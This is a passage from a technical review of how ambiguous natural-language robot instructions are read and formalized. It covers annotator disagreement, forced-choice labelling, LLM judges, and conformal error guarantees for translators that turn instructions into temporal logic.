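
### Ambiguity that divides readers and ambiguity that does not

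Requirements engineers, who specify what a system must do before it is built, have found a way to measure how people interpret a sentence. In 2006, Francis Chantree and colleagues called an ambiguity *nocuous* if readers interpret it differently and *innocuous* if they all interpret it the same way. Whether an ambiguity is nocuous therefore depends on the readers as well as the text.

Yang, de Roeck and colleagues (2010), in *A Methodology for Automatic Identification of Nocuous Ambiguity*, used the Chantree dataset, in which 17 computing professionals judged 138 phrases from requirements documents. In each phrase, a word next to an "and" or "or" might belong to both of the joined items or only to the nearer one. The judges could choose either reading or answer "ambiguous". The *certainty* of a reading is the share of all judges who chose it, and a phrase is nocuous if no reading's certainty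 exceeds a chosen threshold. Here are two of the phrases at two possible thresholds:

| Phrase | Both items | Nearer item | "Ambiguous" | Highest certainty | 60% threshold | 80% threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| security and privacy requirements | 12 | 1 | 4 | 71% | innocuous | nocuous |
| electrical characteristics and interface | 4 | 4 | 9 | 24% | nocuous | nocuous |

Judges who answer "ambiguous" count toward the total but support neither reading, so a phrase is more likely to be nocuous when readers notice its ambiguity. Yang and colleagues suggest a higher threshold for safety-critical documents, where ambiguity is less tolerable, and a lower one for something like a cookbook. They also collected judgements on 200 pronouns, such as the "it" in an instruction to convert one image to another and then display it. Over 60 percent of the pronouns were nocuous at a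 threshold of 90 percent or more, but fewer than eight of the 200 were at a threshold of 40 percent or less.

They then trained classifiers to predict the verdicts from cues such as how often two nouns occur together. For the phrases with "and" or "or", accuracy averaged more than 75 percent. For pronouns, only 30 to 60 percent of the warnings were right.

The certainty figures are rough. A share of 71 percent among 17 judges is compatible with a share of about 47 to 87 percent in the population they came from. The judges also saw each sentence without its surrounding text, a weakness Yang and colleagues acknowledge.

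A robot can make a serious mistake by ignoring a minority reading, even when the ambiguity is classed as innocuous. If 15 of 17 people took the A/B/C instruction in the local sense, the certainty would be 88 percent, and the ambiguity would be innocuous at a threshold of 80 percent. The other two people would still expect the robot to stay out of A. They may be competent hearers, so their reading can be valid even though it is unpopular.

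### Deriving readings from grammar

A survey can only compare readings someone has already thought of. Fushimi and colleagues generate readings from the sentence's grammar in three steps.

First, a parser analyses the sentence using Combinatory Categorial Grammar, which gives each word a category that determines what it can combine with. An ordinary translator keeps only the best parse, but this method keeps up to 40. The local and global readings of the A/B/C instruction come from different parses.

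The second step uses fixed templates to turn each parse into a formula. "Reach X" becomes "eventually X", "avoid X" becomes "always not X", "while" becomes "and", and "within 10 seconds" becomes the time interval. The software combines the templates in the order set by the parse. Every parse uses the same templates, so any difference between the formulas comes from how the words are grouped.

In the last step, the software discards incomplete formulas and rewrites the rest in a standard form, so that equivalent formulas become identical. It then merges the identical formulas, adds up their parser scores, and rescales the totals to sum to 1.

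Fushimi and colleagues tried the method on 12 sentences. It gave one formula for each of the seven unambiguous sentences. For the other five, it gave exactly the readings the researchers had identified by hand. They also asked GPT-5.4 to list every reading of those five, using a single prompt in March 2026.

| Instruction, shortened | Readings | Weights from the parser | Readings GPT-5.4 found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
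| B or C in 10 s, avoiding A | 2 | 0.68, 0.32 | 2 |
| B in 10 s or C in 15 s, avoiding A | 2 | 0.86, 0.14 | 2 |
| B in 10 s, then C in 15 s, avoiding A | 2 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0 |
| B, then C, then D, avoiding A | 3 | 0.93, 0.06, 0.01 | 3 |
| B, then C or D, avoiding A | 5 | 0.50, 0.48, 0.015, 0.005, 0.0001 | 4 |

Most of GPT-5.4's errors were about timing. In the third sentence, it had the robot start avoiding A on arrival at C, when the trip was over. No grouping of the words gives that meaning, so this is a misreading. The grammar-based method can't make this mistake, but the comparison is small, and the researchers wrote both the templates and the list of correct readings.

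The weights are a poor guide to validity. In the third sentence, the reading in which the robot avoids A throughout gets a weight of 0.01, yet many people would probably understand the sentence that way. A system that dropped readings with weights below 0.05 would exclude that reading.

The method also misses whole classes of readings. Each expression has one template, so it can't represent two senses of a word, such as "reach" meaning to stop in a region or merely to touch it. It needs explicit times, so "Reach B" with no deadline is outside its scope. And because "while" always becomes "and", the robot has to avoid A for the full interval, even after it has arrived. A competent hearer could easily take "while avoiding A" to cover only the trip, which calls for a different formula:

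¬A U[0,10] (B ∨ C)

Here U means *until*, so the robot must reach B or C within ten seconds and stay out of A until then, but may enter A afterwards. The local reading also has a version that ends on arrival, so the sentence has at least four defensible formulas, of which the method finds two.

Grammar can also allow readings that should be excluded. Groucho Marx's line "I shot an elephant in my pajamas" has a grammatical parse in which the elephant is wearing the pajamas. The parser's score might rank such a reading lower, but ruling it out requires knowing that elephants don't wear pajamas.

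## What disagreement between annotators shows about intent

One way to apply the hearer's standard of validity is to ask several annotators how they understand an instruction. Suppose ten annotators read the A/B/C instruction. Six choose the local formula and four choose the global one.

A split between annotators over two formulas has two common explanations. On the *noise* view, the instruction has one true label and the annotators who chose the other one made a mistake, so a dataset builder who holds this view records the majority answer. On the *information* view, the split is evidence that the instruction has several acceptable labels, so the builder keeps both formulas in a set-valued label.

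### What happens when more people answer

The two views lead to different predictions as the number of annotators grows. Suppose the local formula is the only right answer and each annotator independently picks the wrong one 20 percent of the time. With five annotators, at least two will be wrong in about 26 percent of cases, so a 3–2 split does little to distinguish the two views. With 100 annotators, the chance that 40 or more are wrong is about four in a million. But if 40 percent of people read the sentence in the global sense, the minority share stays near 40 percent however many people answer.

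Most of the evidence comes from natural language inference, a task in which annotators decide whether a statement follows from a short text (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reviews two large studies. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski collected labels from 50 crowdworkers on each of nearly 500 items and concluded that noise could not explain the disagreements. ChaosNLI has 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items, and annotators still disagreed on most of them. These items were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, so the result doesn't show how common such items are.

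A split that persists as more annotators are added can't be explained by occasional independent slips, but it could still come from a shared mistake. If a sentence is easy to misread, 40 percent of readers may misread it the same way, and adding another thousand readers will not change that. The noise view is therefore consistent with the ChaosNLI result if some items are much harder than others.

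Counting a label as valid if even one person chooses it also becomes less reliable as annotators are added. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, compared four datasets of online messages rated for harmful content. In three of them, five or six people rated each message, and on average between 35 and 58 percent of the available ratings were chosen by at least one person. In the fourth, where about 32 people rated each message for offensiveness on a five-point scale, 92 percent of the ratings were chosen at least once, and the annotators were unanimous on only 0.5 percent of messages. The datasets cover different topics, so the number of annotators may not explain the whole gap, but each additional annotator is another chance for a wrong label to be chosen. If each person has a 2 percent chance of choosing a particular wrong label, that label gets at least one vote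 about 10 percent of the time with five annotators and 48 percent of the time with 32.

### Reasonable answers and forced choices

Most annotation tasks ask for one answer even when the annotator thinks two are acceptable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study what this does to the data. They set out a full model of the process in an earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. Applied to the A/B/C instruction, it has three steps:

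1. Each annotator has a *response set*, which contains every answer that he or she would consistently find reasonable after careful thought. Here it can be {local}, {global} or {local, global}.
2. The annotator may make an error, for instance by overlooking a reading, so the set actually in mind may differ from the careful one.
3. If the task allows only one answer, the annotator picks one from that set. This is a *forced choice*.

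Let θ* be the list of shares of the population with each careful response set. Let the matrix E hold the probabilities of moving from one set to another by error, and let the matrix F hold the probabilities of picking each answer from a given set. The shares of forced choices, O, are then

O = F(Eθ*)

Suppose that people who accept both readings pick between them by tossing a fair coin. F is then:

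| | {local} | {global} | {local, global} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picks local | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Picks global | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

Two populations of annotators who never make errors could still read the same sentence differently. In the first, each person thinks the sentence has only one meaning, but they disagree about which one. In the second, most people notice that it has two.

| Share of annotators who | Population 1 | Population 2 |
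| --- | --- | --- |
| accept only the local reading | 60% | 20% |
| accept only the global reading | 40% | 0% |
| accept both | 0% | 80% |
| **pick local when forced** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **pick global when forced** | **40%** | **40%** |
| find the local reading acceptable | 60% | 100% |
| find the global reading acceptable | 40% | 80% |

In population 2, the 60 percent who pick local consist of the 20 percent who accept only local and half of the 80 percent who accept both readings. A dataset of forced choices would look the same for both populations. But if a builder counts a reading as valid when at least half of annotators accept it, population 1 has one valid reading and population 2 has two.

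Errors make disagreement between annotators even harder to interpret. Suppose one in ten of the people in population 2 who accept both readings overlooks the global one. The share with both in mind then falls from 80 to 72 percent, and the share with only the local reading rises from 20 to 28 percent. When forced to choose, 64 percent pick the local reading (28 plus half of 72) and 36 percent pick the global one. Many other combinations of beliefs and errors would give the same figures.

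Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if no annotator can have a set with more than one answer, even if nobody makes errors. Their proof treats recovery as a system of equations, which in the example has three unknown shares and only two observed ones. The column of F for {local, global} is a mixture of the other two columns, so a group of people who accept both readings can always be replaced by a suitable mix of people who each accept one without changing the observed shares. This is true even if we know that people who accept both choose by tossing a fair coin.

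The simplest remedy is to add an answer such as "either reading is reasonable" and tell annotators to use it whenever they accept both. Another is to let them tick every answer they find reasonable. For an existing dataset of forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking for both a forced choice and all reasonable answers on a small sample, then estimating how often people who picked one option would also accept the other. In the example, nobody in population 1 who picked the global reading would also accept the local one, while everybody in population 2 who picked it would, and a small sample would be enough to show this difference.

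The model assumes that all annotators with the same response set for an item have the same error rates and choose from that set in the same way. Real annotators probably differ in both. For example, when both readings seem valid, a person trained on the last-antecedent rule might always choose the local one, while a safety engineer might always choose the global one.

### Choosing an AI judge from forced choices

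Guerdan and colleagues developed their model for AI judges, language models that replace people in rating the outputs of other AI systems. Developers usually choose a judge by checking how often it agrees with human raters who gave one answer each. The experiment tested whether judges chosen this way perform well at the task they are later used for.

The study tested nine commercial language models on 11 rating tasks, including rating comments for toxicity and summaries for relevance, fluency and factual consistency. The researchers prompted each model both for a single answer and for every answer that could reasonably apply, repeating each prompt ten times per item. They then considered two jobs for a model acting as a judge. In content filtering, the judge decides which outputs to suppress, and a good judge makes the same decisions as the human population. In prevalence estimation, the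 judge estimates how many outputs have some property, such as toxicity.

Both jobs depend on response sets, because an output counts as toxic when a large enough share of people find "toxic" a reasonable rating. Suppose 40 percent of raters choose "toxic" for a comment when forced to pick one rating, and 30 percent of the others would have accepted it. The share who find the rating reasonable is 40 percent plus 0.3 × 60 percent, or 58 percent. A filter with a 50 percent cut-off would let the comment through if it used the forced choices, but suppress it if it used the response sets.

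Judges chosen by agreement with forced choices performed up to 31 percent worse than judges chosen with response sets, though on some tasks both methods picked the same judge. The figure in the earlier version was 34 percent, based on five models and a single toxicity dataset.

On one fluency task, an agreement measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo added 28 percentage points of error to the estimate. The main cause was that models differ in how they pick one answer when they consider several reasonable. When they answered "not fluent", some models would also have accepted "fluent" about 10 percent of the time, and others about 53 percent.

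The experiment's weak point is that the researchers had to simulate the human response sets, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed various rates at which people who gave the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one, and took the range of rates from the AI models. When the assumed rate was below about 20 to 30 percent, the best measure based on forced choices did almost as well as response sets. The experiment shows that forced choices can mislead, but how much they mislead in practice depends on the actual human rate, which nobody measured.

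A translator of robot instructions faces the same risk. If the annotators and the translator both accept the local and global readings of the A/B/C instruction but choose different ones, a comparison of their single answers will count the difference as an error even though they agree on which readings are valid.

### Asking annotators to check one another

Response sets show which answers people accept, but an annotator can include an answer by mistake. Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to separate such mistakes from real alternatives by adding a second round of annotation.

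In the first round, four annotators labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI. They could give an item more than one label, but had to write a one-sentence explanation for each. This produced 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They saw all the pairs for each item, including their own, without the writers' names.

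A pair is *self-validated* if its own writer approves it in the second round, and *peer-validated* if at least two of the other three annotators do. Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if none of its explanations is self-validated. In one item, for example, the text says that newspaper preprints might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the statement to assess is that they can cost as much as $5.

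| Label | Explanation, in brief | Writer, second round | Other three annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entailment | $5 for a piece of newspaper | rejects | all reject |
| Neutral (two writers) | the text gives no maximum | both approve | all approve |
| Contradiction | the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | rejects | two approve, one rejects |

From the first-round labels alone, the item would seem to have three possible answers. The second round removes entailment, because no annotator still defends it. Contradiction is harder to classify because the annotator who proposed it withdrew it, so it counts as an error, but two others found the explanation convincing, so it passes peer validation.

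Across the dataset, the second round removed some of the disagreement but not all of it:

| | Different labels per item | Agreement (Krippendorff's α) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before validation | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| After self-validation | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| After peer validation | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Krippendorff's α is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and about 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Part of the increase after peer validation comes from the method itself, because removing labels that most people reject raises agreement. The withdrawals are more informative. In the first round, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (about 15 percent) lost the support of everyone who had proposed them. The noise view therefore explains a good part of the disagreement in this dataset, but many items still have several labels that their writers defend after having time to reconsider.

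The method has limits. A writer might withdraw a defensible label after reading a more persuasive explanation for another, or stubbornly keep a bad one. If most of the group shares a misunderstanding, labels based on it will pass peer validation. The group was also small and uniform, consisting of master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) later used the same data to look for the sources of disagreement, applying a statistical model of measurement error that separates the difficulty of each item from stable differences between annotators. In formalization, a robot instruction probably deserves a closer look if many annotators split on it but agree on the rest. If one annotator attaches every closing phrase to the nearest item, the dissent reflects that person's habit more than any particular instruction, although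 the habit may still be a legitimate way to read English.

In a second round on the A/B/C instruction, one annotator might defend the global formula by writing that "while avoiding A" describes how to carry out the whole task. Another might defend the local formula because the phrase comes directly after "reach C". Both explanations would probably hold up. Someone who chose a formula that sends the robot into A would have trouble explaining it and would probably withdraw it.

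### Fifty-two versions of a speed limit

Annotators usually choose from a short list. When people write the formalization themselves, they can disagree about matters that nobody thought to list. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a paper presented in 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti had 52 programmers automate speed limit enforcement. Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* describes the experiment. A sensor in a car recorded its speed during an hour-long commute, and each programmer, working alone, wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets.

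The number of tickets for this one journey ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The results varied this much even though a speed limit looks easy to formalize, since speed and limit are both numbers and a speeding driver is liable whatever she intended.

The programmers had to make decisions that a police officer with a speed gun rarely faces. Suppose the limit is 60 mph and six readings, a second apart, are 61, 63, 62, 59, 62 and 61. Here are four possible programs:

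| Rule in the program | Tickets |
| --- | --- |
| One for each reading above 60 | 5 |
| One for each unbroken run of readings above 60 | 2 |
| One for the journey if any reading is above 60 | 1 |
| One for each reading above 65, to allow a margin | 0 |

The four programmers disagree about what counts as one offence and whether the rule should include the police's usual tolerance, though they could all agree on what "above 60" means and on every recorded speed. In the actual experiment, hills pushed the car over the limit even when its cruise control was set exactly at the limit, which is a reason to allow some margin. According to Practical Ethics, the researchers explained that legislators had not written such laws with automated enforcement in mind.

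The spread of tickets is good evidence that the law leaves something unspecified, but it does little to show that every program is a valid interpretation. Under the rule of one ticket per sensor reading, the same drive would produce about twice as many tickets if the sensor took two readings a second instead of one. The law is unlikely to make the number of offences depend on the equipment. Some programmers might well have withdrawn this rule if a second round like that of Weber-Genzel and colleagues had required them to explain it.

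The programmers had no legal training, and lawyers might have done better at spotting such consequences. But legal knowledge doesn't seem to remove the variation. Escher's *Cod(e)ifying The Law* describes a later experiment in which experts in law and in computer science built tools to advise the public on a statute. In preliminary results, both legal experts and programmers varied considerably in how they understood and encoded the statute.

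Each programmer also had to deliver a single program, so anyone who thought that either one ticket or two could be right had to choose. The fifty-two programs therefore do not show how many programmers thought their own rule was the only correct one.

### From labels to valid readings, and from readings to intent

When annotators must choose one reading and errors are rare, the share who pick a reading is a lower bound on the share who accept it, because those who pick it find it acceptable. If 40 percent of a population pick the global reading, at least 40 percent accept it, and possibly everyone does. A small sample makes this bound less certain. If four out of ten annotators pick the global reading, the share of the population who would pick it could plausibly be anywhere from about 17 to 69 percent.

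The lower bound is useful for the A/B/C instruction because it is well above the rate of careless slips one would expect from competent annotators. For a reading with one vote in 32, the lower bound is nearly useless, and an explanation that other annotators accept would be better evidence than another 30 votes. An unpopular reading can still be valid, so a low share should prompt a check rather than automatic removal.

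Agreement between annotators doesn't prove that an instruction has only one valid reading. Suppose every annotator accepts both readings of the A/B/C instruction, but they all use the last-antecedent rule to choose between them. The forced choices are then 100 percent local, although every annotator would call the global reading reasonable if asked. This could easily happen in a team that shares a training manual. Its calibration set would show no disagreement, and a translator that returned the global formula would be marked wrong, though no annotator would fully believe it was.

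People can also agree on a label for different reasons. Weber-Genzel and colleagues describe earlier work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that annotators often gave different explanations for the same label. In formalization, such agreement can hide two incompatible readings. Annotators who watch a robot go to C without entering A will all say that it complied, whichever reading they have in mind. If a test set doesn't include a trip to B through A, annotators could therefore agree on every label while disagreeing about the rule.

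A form that offers only the local and global formulas will also miss people who think the robot may enter A after it arrives. The traffic experiment avoided this problem by letting the programmers write their own rules.

Even a perfect record of annotators' response sets shows only how hearers interpret an instruction, and the robot's user is a speaker. If 60 percent of annotators pick the local reading, that doesn't mean 60 percent of the people who type the sentence intend it. People who, like the warehouse supervisor, have a particular reason to mention A may mean the global reading more often than strangers would guess from the text. Guarantees that average over readings therefore depend on an extra assumption, that the share of annotators who pick a reading matches how likely users are to mean it. Testing this assumption would require asking people what they meant soon after they typed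 such an instruction, then comparing their answers with the annotators' choices.

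## Guarantees measured against one reference formula

A builder can avoid most of these questions about readers by recording one formula for each instruction and counting any output not equivalent to it as an error. Two systems that translate instructions into temporal logic work this way. ConformalNL2LTL is designed to translate a chosen share of instructions correctly, and it requests human help when its confidence is low. SCP-NL2TL withholds formulas that appear unreliable and never requests help.

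### Building a formula piece by piece

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) translates instructions into Linear Temporal Logic (LTL), which resembles Signal Temporal Logic but has no clock times. It splits each translation into a series of small questions. At each step, a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) receives the instruction and the formula so far, and proposes the next piece: an operator, a bracket or a basic statement such as "the robot has picked up box 1".

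The software normally collects ten answers to each question and uses the share of valid answers that agree to measure confidence. In the paper's example, which uses five attempts, the instruction is "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" and the formula so far is "eventually (". Two attempts give "red box", one gives "red package", one gives "green bottle" and one breaks the naming rules. The software discards the invalid answer and merges "red package" into "red box" because their meanings are close. "Red box" then has a share of 0.75 and "green bottle" has 0.25.

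Calibration sets the minimum share an answer needs to be kept. The steps of one translation depend on each other, so they are not exchangeable, but whole instructions can be. Each calibration instruction therefore gets a single score, which is 1 minus the lowest share that either of two models gave to the correct piece at any step. With 200 calibration instructions and a 95 percent target, the threshold is the 191st lowest score. If that score is 0.6, the software keeps every answer with a share of at least 0.4.

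When only one answer survives, the software adds it to the formula. When several survive, it asks a second model, DeepSeek V3, the same question and keeps the answers that survive for both models. If there are still several, a person chooses. If the correct piece is missing, the person can stop the translation, which counts as a failure.

The theorem guarantees that the finished formula is equivalent to the instruction with probability at least 1 − α. With at least that probability, the correct piece survives at every step, so it is either the only answer left or one the person can choose. This guarantee is stronger than a bound on joint risk because a system can't meet it by abstaining on everything.

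Sundarsingh and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 instructions with reference formulas. For each target they drew 200 instructions for calibration and 20 for testing, repeated this ten times, and checked the outputs by hand.

| Target | Success, two models | Instructions needing a person | Success, GPT-4o only | Instructions needing a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% |
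| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

Each success rate comes from only about 200 test translations, so chance could easily explain shortfalls of less than a percentage point. The second model mainly saves human effort. With both models and a 99 percent target, a person had to answer 0.38 percent of the individual questions, down from 7.43 percent when GPT-4o worked alone. For comparison, always taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer gave the right formula for 87.4 percent of a sample of 182 instructions.

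### What the user has to get right

The theorem assumes a "benign user", who picks the correct piece whenever the software offers it. The correct piece can be hard to recognize. Without the deadline, the formula for the A/B/C instruction is F B ∨ (F C ∧ G ¬A) under the local reading and F (B ∨ C) ∧ G ¬A under the global one. The formulas first differ at the second piece, which is "B" in the local formula and an opening bracket in the global one. A warehouse supervisor choosing between "B" and "(" would need to foresee how each formula would end.

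Even people who work with LTL misread it. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied researchers and learners in four rounds over two years and found several misconceptions about what LTL formulas mean. The assumption is therefore most plausible when the helper is an engineer who knows both the logic and what the speaker wanted.

Equivalent formulas cause a smaller problem, because several next pieces can be correct. For example, "always not A" and "not eventually A" mean the same thing but begin with different pieces. During calibration, Sundarsingh and colleagues treat only one version as correct, which they build by taking the correct piece that GPT-4o proposed most often at each step. The user has to follow the same rule, so the software must show the share of GPT-4o's proposals that each option received. The rule applies only to formulas with the same meaning, so it does not make a rival reading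 correct.

### Withholding a finished formula

Wang and colleagues score the translator's finished formula in two ways, without changing the translator. For back-translation, GPT-5.2 turns the formula into English without seeing the original instruction. GPT-5.4 then compares this English version with the instruction and rates their agreement on logical structure, temporal operators, time limits and overall meaning. The score is 1 minus the average rating. For repeated sampling, the translator makes five attempts, and the score is 1 minus the share of attempts in the largest group of equivalent formulas. If four of the five formulas are equivalent, the score is 0.2.

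The system averages the sampling and back-translation scores and accepts formulas whose average is no higher than the threshold set by the joint-risk rule. On Signal Temporal Logic (STL), the average was higher for a wrong translation than for a right one 70.6 percent of the time, compared with 65.5 percent for sampling alone, 63.4 percent for back-translation alone, and 50 percent for guessing.

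The tests covered STL, LTL and SpaTiaL, a logic for spatial relations between objects. GPT-5.2 translated instructions into STL and LTL after being given twenty examples, and a LLaMA model trained for the task handled SpaTiaL. Wang and colleagues divided the STL and LTL cases into three tiers, according to whether the reference formula had at most two, exactly three, or at least four basic statements. They based the SpaTiaL tiers on how deeply the formula was nested. Each tier had 200 calibration cases and 150 test cases, and the results are averages over 100 random splits.

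| Language | Tier | Wrong if all accepted | Joint risk, 5% budget | Joint risk, 10% budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STL | 1 | 42.3% | abstains on all | 6.9% |
| STL | 2 | 43.4% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| STL | 3 | 55.1% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| LTL | 1 | 64.9% | abstains on all | abstains on all |
| LTL | 2 | 50.3% | abstains on all | 7.7% |
| LTL | 3 | 50.3% | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| SpaTiaL | 1 | 3.7% | 3.4% | 3.5% |
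| SpaTiaL | 2 | 14.9% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| SpaTiaL | 3 | 30.9% | 4.6% | 8.8% |

The system keeps the average risk within both budgets in every tier, but it does so by abstaining. When Wang and colleagues pooled the tiers and set a 10 percent budget, the system accepted 88.9 percent of SpaTiaL translations, 34.7 percent of STL translations and no LTL translations. The STL translator was wrong about 48 percent of the time, so the system could have accepted about 62 percent of its translations with a score that perfectly separated correct from incorrect ones, and about 21 percent with an uninformative score. If the system uses its whole budget on STL, about 29 percent of the formulas it accepts (10 out of every 34.7) are wrong according to the reference.

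### Rival readings marked as errors

All these figures depend on the reference formulas. Sundarsingh and colleagues discuss an instruction in which the robot must "avoid going to region 5 until you reach street 4 while delivering" a pass from house 4 to office 1. Their reference formula allows the delivery at any time, provided the robot stays out of region 5 until it reaches street 4. Another formula requires the whole delivery to happen after the robot reaches street 4. A robot that collects the pass, drives through street 4 and then goes to the office satisfies only the reference formula.

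The researchers acknowledge that the choice between the two formulas depends on how one interprets the "while" clause. They chose the reference because it matched the task they had in mind, and they count the other formula as incorrect, so it gets the same loss as a real mistake. GPT-4o made a real mistake with "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there". It put "stay there" outside the scope of "eventually", so the robot would have to be at the monument from the start, which no competent hearer would take the instruction to mean.

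One of the errors that Wang and colleagues report catching may be another valid reading of the instruction. The instruction makes Y conditional on X and adds that "this scenario has to always hold" during time units 3 to 12. In the reference formula, whenever X occurs, Y must hold from 3 to 12 units later. GPT-5.2's formula applies the rule "if X, then Y" only between units 3 and 12 of the whole run. The system withheld this formula, and the paper describes the time interval as attached to the wrong operator. But "this scenario" could refer to Y alone or to the whole rule, and GPT-5.2's formula fits the second reading.

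The STL and LTL instructions come from the dataset in *NL2TL* (Chen, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023). For about 15,000 of its pairs, a program generated random formulas, GPT-3 described them in English, and people trained in temporal logic corrected the English to match. They followed written guidance and cross-checked each other's first 50 pairs, and the researchers checked every pair at the end. This process is good at catching sentences that cannot mean what the formula means. It is much less likely to reveal that a sentence could also mean something else, because the checker already has a formula that fits.

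The references do not follow a single convention either. One of Chen and colleagues' examples requires Y to happen more than 300 time steps after X. Its formula has no outer "always", so the rule applies only if X is true at the start. The reference in Wang and colleagues' withheld example has an outer "always", so its rule applies every time X happens. Neither example's wording makes clear whether the rule applies once or repeatedly.

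A comparison between translators suggests that such conventions matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 got 48 percent of the translations wrong after seeing twenty examples, while Chen and colleagues' much smaller T5 model from 2023, which was trained on the dataset, got about 2 percent wrong. The smaller model probably doesn't understand English better, but it had thousands of examples from which to learn the dataset's conventions. Its accuracy fell from 97.5 to 90.1 percent on instructions that volunteers wrote. Some of GPT-5.2's errors are surely real mistranslations, but comparison with the reference formulas can't show how many.

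The clearest evidence is the 114 instruction strings that Wang and colleagues found with conflicting references. These conflicts make some errors unavoidable and limit any score computed only from the instruction and the output. Suppose the A/B/C instruction appears twice in a calibration set, once with each reference, and the translator returns the local formula both times with a score of 0.05. One case counts as correct and the other as an error, but no threshold can separate them because their scores are the same.

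Conflicting pairs use up the risk budget. With 200 calibration cases and a 10 percent budget, the rule allows 19 accepted errors. If the accepted cases included ten such pairs, and the translator matched one reference in each, they would account for ten of the 19. The system would then have to reject other formulas, many of them correct, to make room for errors that come from the labels. Some of the 114 conflicts may be simple labelling mistakes, but the count also misses ambiguous instructions that appear only once.

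### Why repeated sampling misses ambiguity

Repeated sampling should help with ambiguity if the model switches between readings. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) describes the idea that a model which recognises an ambiguity should be less certain, so the alternatives should appear across its samples. But sampling measures how much the model's output varies, which can be very different from how much readers disagree.

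Suppose 60 percent of people read the A/B/C instruction in the local sense and 40 percent in the global sense. If the translator chose readings in the same proportions, five attempts would all agree only about 9 percent of the time. If it chose the local reading 99 percent of the time, they would all agree about 95 percent of the time. The instruction is equally ambiguous in both cases, but in the second the translator usually gets a perfect consistency score.

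Language models often behave like the second translator. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) took 539 clear questions and made each ambiguous by removing context. The five models they tested almost never asked for clarification. They usually picked one interpretation and answered confidently, so measured uncertainty was lower on ambiguous questions than on questions the models got wrong. All 16 uncertainty measures became worse at identifying bad answers when the test included ambiguous questions. None of the five was a reasoning model, so newer models may do better. In *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026), most models strongly favoured one interpretation of ambiguous sentences after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests.

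In Wang and colleagues' results, 37.5 percent of the STL translations on which all five attempts agreed did not match the reference. As a result, sampling alone could not support any risk budget below 27 percent, which implies about 160 unanimous errors among the 600 calibration cases. These errors all receive the same consistency score, although some are misreadings that GPT-5.2 repeats and others are probably rival readings or unfamiliar conventions.

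Back-translation catches some repeated misreadings but is poorly suited to detecting rival readings. A faithful English version of the local formula might be "reach B, or reach C and stay out of A". A judge who compares this with the A/B/C instruction has good reason to rate it highly, because it fairly paraphrases one of the instruction's two meanings. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they often can't use their scores to tell ambiguous instructions or convention errors from correct translations.

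ConformalNL2LTL has the same weakness. If GPT-4o answers "B" all ten times after "eventually", the software keeps only that answer. It then consults neither the second model nor the user, and the supervisor never learns there was a choice. If the reference is global, calibration detects the problem, because the correct piece has a share of 0 and the instruction gets the worst possible score of 1. A 5 percent error allowance can absorb up to nine such instructions among 200. With ten, the threshold reaches 1, and the software must keep every possible answer. If the reference is also local, calibration does not detect the problem.

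A model can fail to show an ambiguity that it can identify. GPT-5.4 found both readings of the A/B/C instruction when Fushimi and colleagues asked it to list them all. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) recommends asking for interpretations directly, because different interpretations can lead to the same answer. On three benchmarks, including one for database queries, this method ranked ambiguous inputs above clear ones 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.9 percent for the best method based on answers. It also needed much less computation, but its ranking is still a weak signal of ambiguity.

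### When users read instructions differently from the labels

Sundarsingh and colleagues point out that the person who provides the calibration labels may interpret ambiguous instructions differently from the person who later uses the robot. Such a difference would be a distribution shift, and their guarantee holds only for the distribution they chose.

If the instructions stay the same, the error rate for a new user is at most α + d, where d is the share of instructions for which that user wants a formula that is not equivalent to the reference. This holds because an output can fail the new user only if it was already wrong by the reference or the instruction is one of those counted in d. Suppose 8 percent of instructions have the same structure as the A/B/C sentence, their references all use the local reading, and 40 percent of the people who type these instructions mean the global reading.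 Then d is 3.2 percent, and a 5 percent bound becomes 8.2 percent.

Neither system has been tested on this kind of shift. Sundarsingh and colleagues tried their method on new kinds of tasks, such as relaying messages and greeting people, without recalibrating it. Success fell to 79.5 percent at the 95 percent target and 84.5 percent at the 99 percent target, yet the software flagged only 3.5 and 6 percent of instructions, respectively, for human help.

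Wang and colleagues add a filter that, before translation, rejects instructions unlike those in the calibration data. It helps in some cases, but when they calibrated on the hardest STL tier and tested on the middle one, joint risk was 15.1 percent with or without the filter, above the 10 percent budget. A change of users can be even harder to detect, because a filter that examines only the words will miss it if the new supervisor types the same words as the old one but means something else.

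### When one reference is enough

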